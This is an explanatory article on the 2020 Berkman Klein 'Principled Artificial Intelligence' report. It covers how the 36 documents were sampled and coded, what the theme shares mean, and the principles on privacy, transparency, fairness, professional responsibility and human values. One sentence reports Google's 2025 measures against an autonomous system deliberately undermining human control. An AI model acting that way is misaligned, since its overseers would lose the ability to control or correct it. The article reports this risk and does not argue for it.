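# Privacy, transparency, fairness, professional responsibility and human values in the Principled Artificial Intelligence report

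## How the report was made and what its percentages count

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* is a report by Jessica Fjeld, Nele Achten, Hannah Hilligoss, Adam Nagy and Madhulika Srikumar. The Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at Harvard University, published it in January 2020. It compares 36 principles documents, which are texts that set out how people should generally develop, use or govern artificial intelligence (AI), such as a company's guidelines for its own products or the ethical part of a national AI strategy.

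Companies, governments, advocacy groups and international bodies began publishing statements of principles for AI in large numbers around 2017 and 2018. Fjeld and her co-authors read 36 of them, recorded which of 47 principles each one contained, sorted the principles into eight themes, and calculated the percentage of documents that touched on each theme. They concluded that a "growing consensus" had formed around the eight themes, which they also called a "normative core". Readers have since downloaded the report about 31,000 times from the research repository SSRN. How well the report supports its conclusion depends on which documents the authors picked, how they read them, and what each percentage counts.

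### Where the project came from

Fjeld is a lawyer who taught at Harvard Law School and helped run its Cyberlaw Clinic, which gives free legal help on technology and social justice. In Convergence's *Overcoming Life Challenges & AI Ethics*, a podcast interview from about a year and a half after the report came out, she said she had not thought about AI governance until the Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab won a grant to study it. That work began just as the principles documents started to arrive in her inbox.

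By early 2018, Jessica Fjeld felt she was hearing of a new set of AI principles "every other day", she said in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*. She kept them in open browser tabs and piles of printouts. Some of the vocabulary recurred, but she could not tell from skimming how similar the texts were or which were outliers, so she wanted "some kind of yardstick".

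A first version went online in June 2019. *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project* (Hilligoss, 2019), a post on the clinic's website, described a dataset of 32 documents with up to 80 data points on each, including the body behind the document, its date, its intended audience and its geographical scope. The team wanted to know whether the documents diverged wildly or had enough in common to suggest that shared norms were emerging. It also wanted to know whether writing in the language of ethics or in that of human rights law made a difference to the content. Just under half of the 32 documents referred to human rights. Hilligoss wrote that the team had expected to find some key themes and found eight.

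The team released its chart of the results as a draft, with a form for comments, and planned to publish the final chart, the data and a white paper that summer. The white paper came out in January 2020, by which time the sample had grown to 36 documents. The eight themes had not changed, so the team sorted the documents added after June 2019 under main headings it had already chosen.

### How the authors chose and read the documents

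Principled Artificial Intelligence uses a purposive sample, which means that its authors chose documents deliberately instead of drawing them at random. They wanted variety, and Fjeld told Convergence that they made the set as diverse as they could by type of author, geography, date and other factors. They also wanted influential documents, so they favoured the leading ones that readers were likely to know and refer to.

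This approach was sensible because a random sample needs a complete list to draw from, and nobody had one in a field this new. A small set also suited the report's aim of letting people compare the documents side by side. But the percentages describe only these 36 documents and are not estimates for AI principles at large, so they have no margin of error. Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024) later released a corpus of 436 documents on AI ethics, about twelve times as many.

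Before choosing, the authors had to decide what was eligible, and they left out three sorts of text:

- laws, which bind people in a way that a statement of principles does not;
- texts about a single technology, so that a code of conduct for self-driving cars, say, would not qualify;
- calls for one discrete action, such as a petition to set up a new regulator.

The remaining documents were general statements about how AI should be developed and used. The team worked in five languages, so the search extended well beyond English but did not cover most of the world's languages.

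The authors then coded the documents by hand, reading each one and marking which items on a list it contained. This was slower than a keyword search, but it let them catch passages that express an idea in unexpected words. For example, a document can ask companies to delete personal data on request without using the term "right to erasure", which is the authors' label for that idea. Hand coding also requires somebody to judge whether a vague sentence is close enough to the label to count, and two careful readers will sometimes disagree.

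The researchers drew their list of labels from the documents themselves, not from a theory of what AI ethics ought to include. They named the ideas they found as they read, fixed the list at 47 principles after about twenty documents, and coded the remaining documents against it. This made the later documents comparable with the earlier ones, but if an idea first appeared in the thirtieth document, the coder could only fit it under the nearest existing principle or leave it uncounted.

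Last, Principled Artificial Intelligence grouped the 47 principles into the eight themes. Some principles could easily have gone under a different theme. For example, the ability to appeal against an automated decision is under accountability, while human review of an automated decision is under human control of technology. A person who appeals presumably wants a human to look at the decision, so a different team might well have put the two principles together, which could have changed the figures for both themes.

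The authors describe their scheme for dividing up the material as partial and subjective, and they would not claim that it is the only reasonable one.

### What a percentage stands for

Two kinds of percentage appear in the report. A *principle share* is the percentage of the 36 documents that contain one given principle, such as the right to erasure. A *theme share* is the percentage that contain at least one principle belonging to a theme. The theme shares are the figures that people usually repeat, and they look like this:

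| Theme | Principles in the theme | Theme share | Documents (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 6 | 100% | 36 |
| Privacy | 8 | 97% | 35 |
| Accountability | 10 | 97% | 35 |
| Transparency and explainability | 8 | 94% | 34 |
| Safety and security | 4 | 81% | 29 |
| Professional responsibility | 5 | 78% | 28 |
| Human control of technology | 3 | 69% | 25 |
| Promotion of human values | 3 | 69% | 25 |

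The rest of the text covers five of these themes, which together contain 30 of the 47 principles: privacy, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, professional responsibility, and promotion of human values.

Each of the 36 documents counts for 2.8 percentage points. Fairness leads privacy by one document, and privacy leads transparency by one. The order could have changed if a coder had read one borderline sentence differently. Transparency leads safety and security by five documents, a gap that is harder to attribute to one reader's judgement.

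A theme's share is the percentage of documents that contain at least one of its principles. Privacy, for example, has eight principles. One is a general label for documents that simply call for privacy, and the other seven are more specific. The general principle appears in 33 of the 36 documents, which gives it a principle share of 92%. Two more documents contain a specific privacy principle but not the general one, so the theme's share is 35 documents, or 97%.

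A theme counts as present in a document even if it is mentioned only once. A document with one sentence saying that AI should respect privacy adds as much to the 97% as a document that spends pages on all eight privacy principles. The percentage doesn't measure how much a document contains on the theme, how firmly it is worded, or whether anyone must do anything as a result.

In symbols, let D₁ be the set of documents that contain the first privacy principle, D₂ the set that contain the next, and so on up to D₈. Then:

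theme share = |D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ D₈| ÷ 36

The bars mean "the number of documents in", and the ∪ signs join the sets so that a document in several of them counts once. A theme's share can therefore never be lower than the share of its most common principle, but it can be much higher. Suppose a theme has eight principles, each appears in four documents, and no document contains more than one. The theme would reach 32 documents, or 89%, but each principle would have a share of only 11%, and documents with different principles would have none of the theme's principles in common. In the privacy theme, by contrast, one principle appears in 33 of the 35 documents. For any other theme, readers have to check the principle shares to rule out a case like the hypothetical one.

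A theme with more principles gives a document more ways to be counted under it. This may partly explain why the two themes with the lowest share have three principles each, while accountability, with ten, is near the top. It may also be that where the documents had less on a subject, there were fewer separate ideas to name as principles. The number of principles doesn't fully explain the shares, since every document is counted under fairness, which has only six.

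The accompanying chart sets the documents side by side and marks the themes each one covers. Principled Artificial Intelligence cautions against reading it as a ranking, since covering more themes does not make a document better. A short text on two or three themes may treat them more carefully than a long one that briefly mentions all eight. The chart would not show this difference, because a single mention is enough for a theme to be marked.

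### Who wrote the 36 documents

Principled Artificial Intelligence sorts its documents by five types of author. Governments wrote 13, a little over a third of the sample, and companies wrote 8. Another 7 came from multistakeholder initiatives, which are bodies or projects that bring together several kinds of participant, such as companies, academics and advocacy groups. Civil society organisations wrote 5, about one in seven, and intergovernmental organisations wrote 3.

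The sample also leans towards a few parts of the world. By our own count of the labels on the report's map, the documents divide as follows:

| Place | Documents |
|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 12 |
| Europe | 11 |
| China | 5 |
| Latin America | 3 |
| Japan | 1 |
| India | 1 |
| Singapore | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 |
| G20 (a forum of large economies) | 1 |

The United States, Canada and Europe together account for 23 of the 36 documents, or 64%. India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, accounts for one.

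None of the documents comes from Africa. Fjeld told Convergence that her team, which was multilingual and had members from all over the world, looked for African texts but could not find one that met their definition. She knew of a few African governments that were preparing documents, including Kenya's.

The gap changed how she saw the project. She came to think that the debate over AI's core values, which many people at the time described as maturing, would fall badly short if it ended then, because many of the people AI was likely to affect most had not yet joined it. She reasoned that AI is mainly a tool for efficiency. A program that replaces a social services caseworker can get through far more cases in a day, and governments and companies tend to look for that kind of saving first in the services that marginalised people depend on. She also compared the situation to a long-standing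 complaint that people in the West drew up most human rights standards and then applied them to everyone else. She said that much of her work since the report came out had gone into bringing marginalised and indigenous people into the discussion.

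## What the documents say on privacy and transparency

Almost all of the documents mention privacy and transparency, but far fewer include more specific principles on either. The documents that go into detail also differ, for example on whether a person's permission is enough to justify using their data and whether a company should have to show anyone its source code.

### Privacy

Fjeld and colleagues report these shares for the eight privacy principles:

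| Principle | What it asks for | Principle share | Documents (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (general) | AI systems respect people's privacy | 92% | 33 |
| Control over the use of data | People have some influence over how and why others use their data | 42% | 15 |
| Consent | Nobody uses a person's data without their knowledge and permission | 25% | 9 |
| Privacy by design | Developers build privacy protection into a system from the start | 17% | 6 |
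| New data protection laws | Governments pass or update laws to protect privacy | 17% | 6 |
| Ability to restrict processing | People can make an organisation stop or limit its use of their data | 11% | 4 |
| Right to rectification | People can correct data that is wrong or incomplete | 8% | 3 |
| Right to erasure | People can have their data deleted | 6% | 2 |

The seven specific principles occur 45 times in all, an average of 1.25 per document. The most common, control over the use of data, is rather general. Consent, restriction, correction and deletion are all ways for a person to exercise control, and many documents call for control without explaining what it would involve.

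A low share doesn't have to mean that authors opposed a principle. When most of these documents came out, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gave people the right to correct and delete their data, so some European authors may have seen no need to ask for it.

### Whether permission is enough

Google and IA Latam, a Latin American AI network, treat consent simply as permission. A company asks to use someone's data, and the person agrees or refuses. This is easy to put into practice and leaves the choice with that person. But the Indian government saw that people often agree without knowing what they are agreeing to, and its national AI strategy recommended a mass education campaign.

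A Chinese white paper on AI standards, available in part in English as DigiChina's *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* (2018), contains a more basic objection. The more than 30 academic and industry organisations that worked on it pointed out that existing rules distinguish between collecting data with consent and collecting it without. AI blurs this distinction because a company can use it to infer things that nobody disclosed. It can infer private facts from public data, or facts about a person's friends, relatives and colleagues from that person's online behaviour. Suppose a woman agrees to share her contacts and browsing history, and the company infers from them that her brother is ill. A better consent form would not have helped her brother, because he never saw one.

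The white paper therefore calls for a new definition of informed consent. It recommends that the law regulate the collection and use of data whether or not the person has agreed, and that it begin to regulate uses of AI that could reveal more than people consented to disclose. It also calls for standard procedures for developers to follow in different situations. Such rules would protect the brother in the example but would be harder to enforce than a consent rule, because an inspector can ask to see a record of consent but may be unable to tell what a company has inferred.

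### How much control, and who holds it

IBM said users should always keep control over which data a company uses and in what context. The German government's AI strategy instead seeks a balance between people's right to control their data and the economic potential of large datasets. IBM's promise is clearer, but it is hard to see how a company could keep it after training a model on the data, because deleting a record does not remove what the model has learned from it.

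The German government hoped to strike its balance by using pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, and anonymised data, which should no longer identify anyone. Experts disagreed about how well this works in their evidence to the House of Lords committee that published *AI in the UK* in April 2018, one of the 36 documents. Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute told the committee that AI is very efficient at re-identifying people, even when their details have been removed fairly well. A system can do this by comparing the data with other datasets. Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's Information Commissioner, said she was frustrated by talk of perfect anonymisation, since "there is anonymisation that is sufficient".

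The committee accepted her view for most purposes. It also noted that removing more information to protect privacy can make a dataset less useful. This is a problem for the German plan, because more thoroughly anonymised data may have less economic value.

The documents also differ on who should exercise control, though they usually name the individual. The House of Lords committee saw promise in Open Banking, a British reform that has required banks since January 2018 to let customers share their financial data with other firms. The committee wanted the government to look urgently at similar arrangements outside finance.

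The same committee also considered data trusts, which the British government planned to set up so that organisations could share datasets under agreed rules. Under those plans, the people whose data went into a trust would have had no way to influence its decisions. The committee recommended giving them a voice, for example through regular consultation or personal data representatives.

IEEE, an international association of engineers, proposed a software agent that would decide case by case who could process a person's data and for what purpose. The white paper translated by DigiChina describes a similar "algorithmic agent" that would set different permissions in different situations and manage consent and refusal. An agent could handle far more requests than a person has time to read, but its owner would have to rely on its decisions. Members of a data trust, which could bargain for many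 people at once, might have to accept decisions they disagreed with.

France's AI strategy, led by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani, argues for collective rights over data. Data protection law is mainly about individuals, but AI often affects people as members of a group. For example, if the police use software to choose which neighbourhoods to patrol, its choices may affect everyone who lives there, even if it holds no data on any of them. A resident could not fix this by withdrawing consent or asking for their data to be deleted. A collective right might help, although someone would have to decide who represents the neighbourhood.

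The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed to write ethics guidelines, weakened its position on opt-outs between its draft and final text. In the draft of December 2018, the group wanted governments to systematically offer citizens an express opt-out from automated processing of their data. The final text of April 2019 limited the opt-out to citizen scoring, in which an authority gives people ratings, and to circumstances where fundamental rights make an opt-out necessary. A person whose benefits office used an algorithm to check claims could have opted out under the draft, but probably not under the final text. Principled Artificial Intelligence counts a document on the basis of a single mention, so either version could have counted as including the ability to restrict processing.

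### Transparency and explainability

This theme also has eight principles:

| Principle | What it asks for | Principle share | Documents (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | People can get a system's workings and decisions in a form they can understand and assess | 78% | 28 |
| Transparency | People can oversee how a system operates | 72% | 26 |
| Open source data and algorithms | Developers share data and code for others to study and use | 28% | 10 |
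| Notice of interacting with AI | People know when they are dealing with an AI system | 25% | 9 |
| Notice of an AI decision | People know when an AI system has made a decision about them | 19% | 7 |
| Regular reporting | Organisations routinely publish information about their use of AI | 17% | 6 |
| Right to information | People are entitled to know, for example, what data and logic led to a decision | 11% | 4 |
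| Open government procurement | Governments are open about the AI systems they buy | 3% | 1 |

Explainability and transparency often appear together. Explainability appears in 28 documents and transparency in 26, but only 34 documents contain anything from this theme, so at least 20 (28 + 26 − 34) must contain both.

A system can have either one without the other. A company could publish all its code and still leave a rejected loan applicant with no idea why the system turned them down, while another could keep its code secret but send the applicant a letter explaining the decision. But people often mix up the terms. The House of Lords committee found that its witnesses sometimes used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, so the small gap between 78% and 72% may partly reflect the documents' choice of words.

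The only document that includes open government procurement comes from Access Now, a digital rights organisation. Access Now wanted governments to publish the purpose of any AI system they planned to buy and to give the public time to comment.

### Showing the code or testing the results

The Montreal Declaration, which came out of a public consultation led by the Université de Montréal, contains one of the strongest demands for disclosure. It would give the relevant public authorities and stakeholders access to the code of public and private algorithms so that they could verify and control them. An investigator with the code could find, for instance, that a hiring program gives points for a characteristic that employers cannot legally consider.

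The House of Lords committee noted that source code does not necessarily show why a system made a particular decision. The code does not include the data used for that decision, and the same system may behave very differently with different data. This matters most for deep learning, in which a system passes information through many layers of processing and even its developers cannot always be sure which factors led to a result.

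The T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20, favoured independent testing of a system's effects, which doesn't require access to the code. A tester could submit hundreds of pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the decisions. Similarly, experts from the University of Edinburgh proposed to the Lords that regulators license critical AI systems only if the systems passed standardised tests, regardless of how they worked inside.

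Testing also lets companies keep their trade secrets. The Chinese white paper accepts that companies may protect their core parameters in this way, although its contributors thought the industry had not yet balanced secrecy with transparency. But testers only find the problems they think to look for. If they don't vary the applicant's postcode, they won't learn that the system penalises certain areas. An authority would therefore do best to have both methods available.

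The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's financial firms, warned that excessive transparency could confuse people or help them manipulate a firm's models. If a bank published the exact pattern of payments that triggers a fraud alert, criminals could adjust their payments to avoid it. A regulator can inspect code without publishing it, so this warning is partly compatible with the Montreal Declaration. The conflict is greater when "stakeholders" outside government also want to see the code.

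David Spiegelhalter, a statistician who gave evidence to the Lords, thought that telling "everybody everything" could be unhelpful, and that people need information they can get hold of, understand to some extent and criticise. A regulator might need the training data, while a patient might only need to know which test results were decisive.

Ten documents mention open source sharing, which its supporters tend to value less for transparency than for spreading research and speeding up development. In DigiChina's translation, the Chinese white paper also warns that large companies use open-source algorithms, along with ties to their own platforms, to build systems that make it harder for users to move their data elsewhere.

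### When nobody can explain the system

Some of the Lords' witnesses thought that demands for explanation could go too far. A representative of the chipmaker Nvidia said that people use complex systems every day without understanding them as a whole, and that engineers can still break them into parts and test them. Others thought it unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than human decision-makers, who can be hard to understand too. Requiring an explanation could also mean using a less accurate system. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, is usually easier to follow than a deep neural network, but the network can be more accurate if it has the right data.

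The committee nevertheless thought that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. If a deep neural network could not yet do this, its developers might have to delay certain uses. McCarthy Tétrault's *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, a law firm's summary, calls this one of the report's "most sweeping and decisive" recommendations. It also records some witnesses' concern that people could not properly question a decision if nobody knew how the system had reached it.

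This rule would sometimes keep a more accurate system out of use. The House of Lords committee accepted a similar trade-off for safety-critical systems, where it wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent AI even if it was less powerful and accurate. Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, suggested a more flexible approach. He distinguished between explaining a system's decision-making before anyone uses it and working it out afterwards by testing. He thought society could sometimes do without the advance explanation if the benefits were large and someone compensated those who lost out, but not where fundamental rights were at risk.

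### Two kinds of notice

Nine documents include notice of interacting with AI, and seven include notice of an AI decision. The first clearly applies to chatbots, since a customer may think they are writing to a person. It also extends to passive interactions, such as when a facial recognition camera scans everyone who enters a railway station, even though the system makes no decision that affects most of them. A rule on notice of interaction could require a sign at the station entrance. A rule on notice of decisions might apply only when a match has consequences, such as a security guard refusing to let someone through.

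Both kinds of notice help people use other protections. Someone who does not know that an algorithm rejected their application is unlikely to appeal or ask for an explanation.

### How the authors counted "rights"

For principles with "right" in their name, Fjeld and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a document only if it explicitly described a right or an obligation. In its AI principles, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wanted people harmed by an AI system to be able to challenge the outcome, using easily understood information about the factors and logic behind it. This is very close to a right to information, but the OECD did not call it a right, so its text does not count towards the 11%. Including it would raise the share to 14%.

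The rule probably also explains why Fjeld and colleagues discuss four documents under the right to erasure but count only two, though they do not give a reason. Counting all four would raise the share from 6% to 11%. The shares for rectification, erasure and information are therefore not directly comparable with the share for control over data, which could include documents with much softer wording.

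### What EU law now requires

European Union law now imposes several of these principles. Since 2018 the GDPR has given people rights to correct, delete and restrict the use of their data, subject to conditions, and has required organisations to build in data protection by design. Consent is only one of several legal grounds it accepts for using data. Organisations must also tell people when a machine alone makes a significant decision about them, and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, added a duty to let people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and authorities can now enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Organisations that use emotion recognition or sort people by biometric features must also inform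 those exposed to it, with exceptions for tackling crime, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the main rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, including the duty to tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, a decision about them. The amendment did not change the AI Act's right to an explanation, which has formally applied since August 2026. But that right covers only decisions based on certain high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply until December 2027, so people may struggle to use it before then.

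## What the documents say on fairness, professional duty and human values

Fairness, professional responsibility and the promotion of human values together include fourteen principles. These cover broad questions, such as who should benefit from AI and what its makers owe other people, but many documents address these questions in a word or two.

### Fairness and non-discrimination

Fjeld and colleagues report these shares for the six fairness principles:

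| Principle | What it asks for | Principle share | Documents (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination and the prevention of bias | Organisations reduce bias in AI so that it does not lead to discrimination | 89% | 32 |
| Fairness | AI systems treat people equitably and impartially | 56% | 20 |
| Inclusiveness in design | A wider range of people takes part in developing AI | 47% | 17 |
| Inclusiveness in impact | AI's benefits reach everyone, especially groups that have missed out in the past | 42% | 15 |
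| Representative and high-quality data | Developers use accurate data that suits the purpose and reflects the people concerned | 36% | 13 |
| Equality | People have the same opportunities and protections, whether or not their situations are alike | 25% | 9 |

Equality goes further than fairness, which Fjeld and colleagues connect with treating similar cases similarly. A bank is fair in this sense if it gives the same answer to any two applicants with the same income and debts. But members of one group may have lower incomes because employers kept them out of better jobs, and treating them consistently does not correct that. The EU expert group says that non-discrimination allows people to distinguish between different situations if they have an objective reason, and that equality also requires a fair distribution of the value that technology creates. The Montreal Declaration is more ambitious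 and calls for AI to help end domination based on power, wealth or knowledge.

### Where bias comes from

*Seeking ground rules for AI* (2019), a list of ten recommendations from the New York Times, advises companies to avoid bias by "drawing on diverse data sets". This is sound advice for some problems. For example, if a company trains a face recognition system mostly on pictures of white men, it will probably make more mistakes with everyone else, and more varied pictures should reduce those mistakes.

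Fjeld and colleagues object that this remedy assumes unbiased datasets exist. A firm's promotion records, for example, may be complete and accurate and still reflect twenty years in which managers rarely promoted women. A program that learns from them will tend to continue the pattern. Fjeld and colleagues also doubt that a technical fix is enough to solve a problem that people and institutions created. Their criticism is slightly unfair to the New York Times list, which separately recommends diverse development teams and internal controls such as an ethics board, although its rule on bias mentions only data.

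Human rights and technology groups wrote the *Toronto Declaration* (2018), which is about equality and discrimination in machine learning. It covers both intentional and inadvertent discrimination. Because better data can't stop an organisation that means to discriminate, the declaration places duties on governments and companies throughout the design and use of a system. It also calls for a way for people to obtain a remedy to be in place before the system goes into service.

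The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science and AI, makes a similar distinction in its guidance. It lists six kinds of fairness, including data fairness and application fairness, which concerns the policy aims behind a system and the decisions about where and how to use it. For example, a government might build an accurate program to find fraud but use it only on people who claim benefits and never on people who evade tax. An auditor could check every record in the dataset and find nothing wrong, because the problem would lie in the decision about where to use the program.

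### Who takes part in the design

Under inclusive design, 17 documents call for diverse development teams, a say for the wider public in what AI is used for, or both. Calls for diverse teams are more common. The European Commission, for instance, wanted more women and people with disabilities to work on AI.

Park's *Making AI Inclusive* defines inclusive AI as systems made with active input from people outside the development team. These include "impacted non-users", people who are affected by a system but never operate it. One example is the British students whose A-level results depended on an algorithm in 2020, after the pandemic stopped their exams. A diverse team might have noticed some of that system's problems, but hiring one would not have given the students any input. The 47% covers demands for both diverse teams and outside input, so it does not show how many documents call for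 the latter.

### Why the meaning of fairness matters

Few of the documents define fairness precisely, though much depends on the definition. Google acknowledged in its 2018 principles that telling fair biases from unfair ones "is not always simple" and differs across cultures.

A bank receives loan applications from two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people would repay the loan, and in group B, 20 would. A program that predicts repayment perfectly approves only those 70 people. It treats everyone who would repay the same way, regardless of group, but it approves half of group A and only a fifth of group B.

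The bank could decide to approve 35 people in each group instead. It would then refuse 15 people in group A who would have repaid, and accept 15 people in group B who would not. The number of loans stays at 70, and the approval rates are now equal. The bank could also choose a different equal number:

| Approvals in A and B | Refused, though they would repay | Accepted, though they would not repay |
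|---|---|---|
| 50 and 20 (perfect prediction) | 0 | 0 |
| 20 and 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 35 and 35 | 15 | 15 |
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 30 |

If the bank approves n people in each group, where n is between 20 and 50, it makes at least (50 − n) + (n − 20) = 30 mistakes, though it can choose who bears them. Better software would not help, because the program already predicts perfectly. Equal approval rates are possible without mistakes only if the same share of each group would repay.

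There are reasonable arguments for both policies. A loan that someone cannot repay may leave them worse off, so the extra approvals may not benefit group B. But group B's lower repayment rate may result from past discrimination in jobs or housing, and a bank that bases its approvals strictly on that rate passes the disadvantage on. A principle that only requires fair lending doesn't settle which policy to use, so two banks could both adopt it and treat the same applicants differently. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, notes more generally that people who share an abstract idea of fairness may still disagree about how to apply it.

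Real banks also face a problem the example leaves out. They can only learn whether people repay from the loans they make, so they know least about the groups they have refused most often.

### Professional responsibility

The principles in this theme are for the people who design, build and deploy AI systems:

| Principle | What it asks for | Principle share | Documents (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
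| Multistakeholder collaboration | Developers and users of AI consult the groups that have a stake in it | 64% | 23 |
| Responsible design | Designers think carefully about the effects of what they build | 44% | 16 |
| Consideration of long-term effects | Developers pay attention to likely effects in the more distant future | 33% | 12 |
| Accuracy | Developers make sure that systems give correct results | 19% | 7 |
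| Scientific integrity | Developers follow established professional and scientific standards | 6% | 2 |

Multistakeholder collaboration can mean consultation on one product or cooperation on global policy. The EU expert group advised developers to consult the people a system might affect and to keep asking for their views after launch. A Chinese government committee on AI governance called for exchanges across borders and a broad international consensus on rules and standards. A software team can consult people about a product in a few weeks, but global cooperation is mainly a job for diplomats and regulators and gives engineers little guidance on how to behave.

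If Fjeld and colleagues had put collaboration under another theme, professional responsibility would still have kept at least 16 of its current 28 documents, because responsible design, its next most common principle, appears in 16. The exact number depends on how much the documents containing the other four principles overlap.

One reason France's AI strategy gives for responsible design is that lawmakers take longer to write rules than programmers take to write code. It therefore wants engineers and researchers to study ethics in their training. This would help an engineer recognise a harmful product, but it might not help them stop an employer from selling it.

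Some documents state accuracy as a goal, while others set out a process for achieving it. Google's 2018 principles aim to make "high-quality and accurate information readily available". The EU expert group described a process in which developers would define accuracy for their use, measure it, assess the harm that errors cause and work to reduce those errors. If some errors were unavoidable, the system should indicate how likely they were.

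The process is more demanding, but a goal alone can be easy to meet in a useless way. If one person in a hundred has a disease, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99% of the time. A developer who considers how its errors affect patients would reject it.

Most of the twelve documents on long-term effects call for general foresight, for example about how AI might change work. The Beijing AI Principles, which a research institute published with several universities and companies in 2019, also call for continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI that could far surpass them. Nobody in 2019 could examine a superintelligent system the way a company can study what its scheduling software does to warehouse jobs.

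In February 2025, Google wrote in *Responsible AI* that AGI was "coming into sharper focus". The post announced new measures against the risk that an autonomous system might deliberately undermine human control. Google put these measures in its Frontier Safety Framework, a separate set of procedures for its most powerful models. Google's revised principles do not mention AGI.

Only Google and IEEE included scientific integrity. Google committed to open inquiry and intellectual rigour, while IEEE wanted developers to define measures of how well their systems work and make those measures available. Both organisations may have included it because engineers and other technical experts have a large influence in them.

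### Promotion of human values

This theme has three principles:

| Principle | What it asks for | Principle share | Documents (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraged to benefit society | People use AI for the public good | 64% | 23 |
| Human values and human flourishing | AI fits social norms, core cultural beliefs and humanity's best interests | 44% | 16 |
| Access to technology | AI and its benefits are widely available | 31% | 11 |

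Of the 25 documents in the theme, 23 include the principle that AI should benefit society. IEEE made increased human well-being a primary criterion of success for AI. In 2018, Google promised to consider a broad range of social and economic factors and to go ahead where it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks.

Suppose a video app adopts a system that keeps people watching longer, which raises advertising revenue but makes many users lose an hour of sleep. Under IEEE's criterion, the designers would have to treat the lost sleep as a product failure unless the users gained more in other ways. Under Google's test, the company could weigh the harm against wider economic gains, including gains to people who never use the app. IEEE's criterion protects users better, but well-being is difficult and slow to measure. Google's test is easier to apply to a product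 with mixed effects, although the company that hopes to profit also judges whether the gains outweigh the harm.

Access to technology is similar to inclusiveness in impact, which belongs to the fairness theme. Patients can benefit from a program that reads X-rays without using it themselves. Access also concerns whether a clinic in a poor region can get the program, and several documents warn that without such access, AI will widen existing gaps in wealth.

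The documents also differ on human values. Smart Dubai, a city government body, wanted to give AI systems human values. The OECD's 2019 principles, as quoted in its later review (OECD, 2024), instead asked the people and organisations involved to respect human rights and democratic values "throughout the AI system lifecycle", from planning a system to retiring it.

Developers can prevent some harms by building values into a system, such as by training a chatbot not to insult people. But a government could use the same chatbot to identify its critics, and the developer's training might not prevent this. The OECD's wording applies to the government as well as the developer. Neither approach settles which values should take priority when they conflict, such as when a society's prevailing norms keep women out of certain jobs.

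### Why sustainability did not become a theme

Fjeld and colleagues treat the environment as one of the public goals under benefit to society, rather than as a separate principle or theme. They name only two documents that include it there, so it was apparently too rare to form a theme.

But that number looks too low. In the same chapter, the authors quote UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, which wanted AI to protect and even improve the planet's ecosystems. The Montreal Declaration has a whole principle on sustainable development, the EU expert group made environmental well-being part of one of its seven requirements, and the OECD's 2019 principles include "protecting natural environments". Counting only those four, sustainability would appear in 11% of the documents, more than scientific integrity or the right to erasure. That is still a weak basis for a theme,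 but open government procurement was counted as a principle when only one document included it. The authors may have found some of these passages after they had settled on their list of principles.

### How the OECD and Google revised their principles

The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds "environmental sustainability" to the aims at the end of its first principle. The review that preceded it called this a "minor addition", but the OECD listed it among the key changes when it announced the new text.

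The review also describes AI systems' energy use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions. It interprets the first principle as support for more energy-efficient AI, but the principle does not mention AI's own consumption. Most of the national projects it lists under sustainable development use AI to help the environment, such as Portugal's use of AI against illegal fishing. A government could run many such projects without considering how much electricity its AI systems need.

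On human values, the OECD now asks those who develop and use AI to address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. According to the review, generative AI had made false content more realistic and convincing. Fairness remains in the list of values but is still not defined.

Google, by contrast, dropped its promise about accurate information when it replaced its principles in February 2025. The section on bias used to name characteristics such as race, gender and income, but the current text, Google's *AI Principles*, has only a few words about avoiding "unfair bias". Google still promises to apply the scientific method and open inquiry, now under the heading of "bold innovation", and still requires likely benefits to substantially outweigh foreseeable risks. Because Fjeld and colleagues count a principle even if a document mentions it only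 once, the new text would probably keep its marks for bias, scientific integrity and benefit to society, and lose only the one for accuracy.

Much of the change would therefore not appear in the marks. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google also removed its promises not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google had also promised not to build technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of human rights. The new text instead mentions oversight and due diligence to align Google's work with those principles. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls this an "almost meaningless reference".

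Google explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. It also said it would keep assessing each project's benefits and risks. In 2018, Google ruled out weapons projects regardless of their benefits, but it can now approve one if it judges the benefits large enough.

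## Whether the counts show agreement across authors and regions

Fjeld and colleagues have good reason to call their eight themes a consensus. Google, a Chinese government committee and an international federation of trade unions have very different interests, but all wrote about fairness. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Can AI Be Virtuous* (2020), Fjeld pointed to this convergence around general themes.

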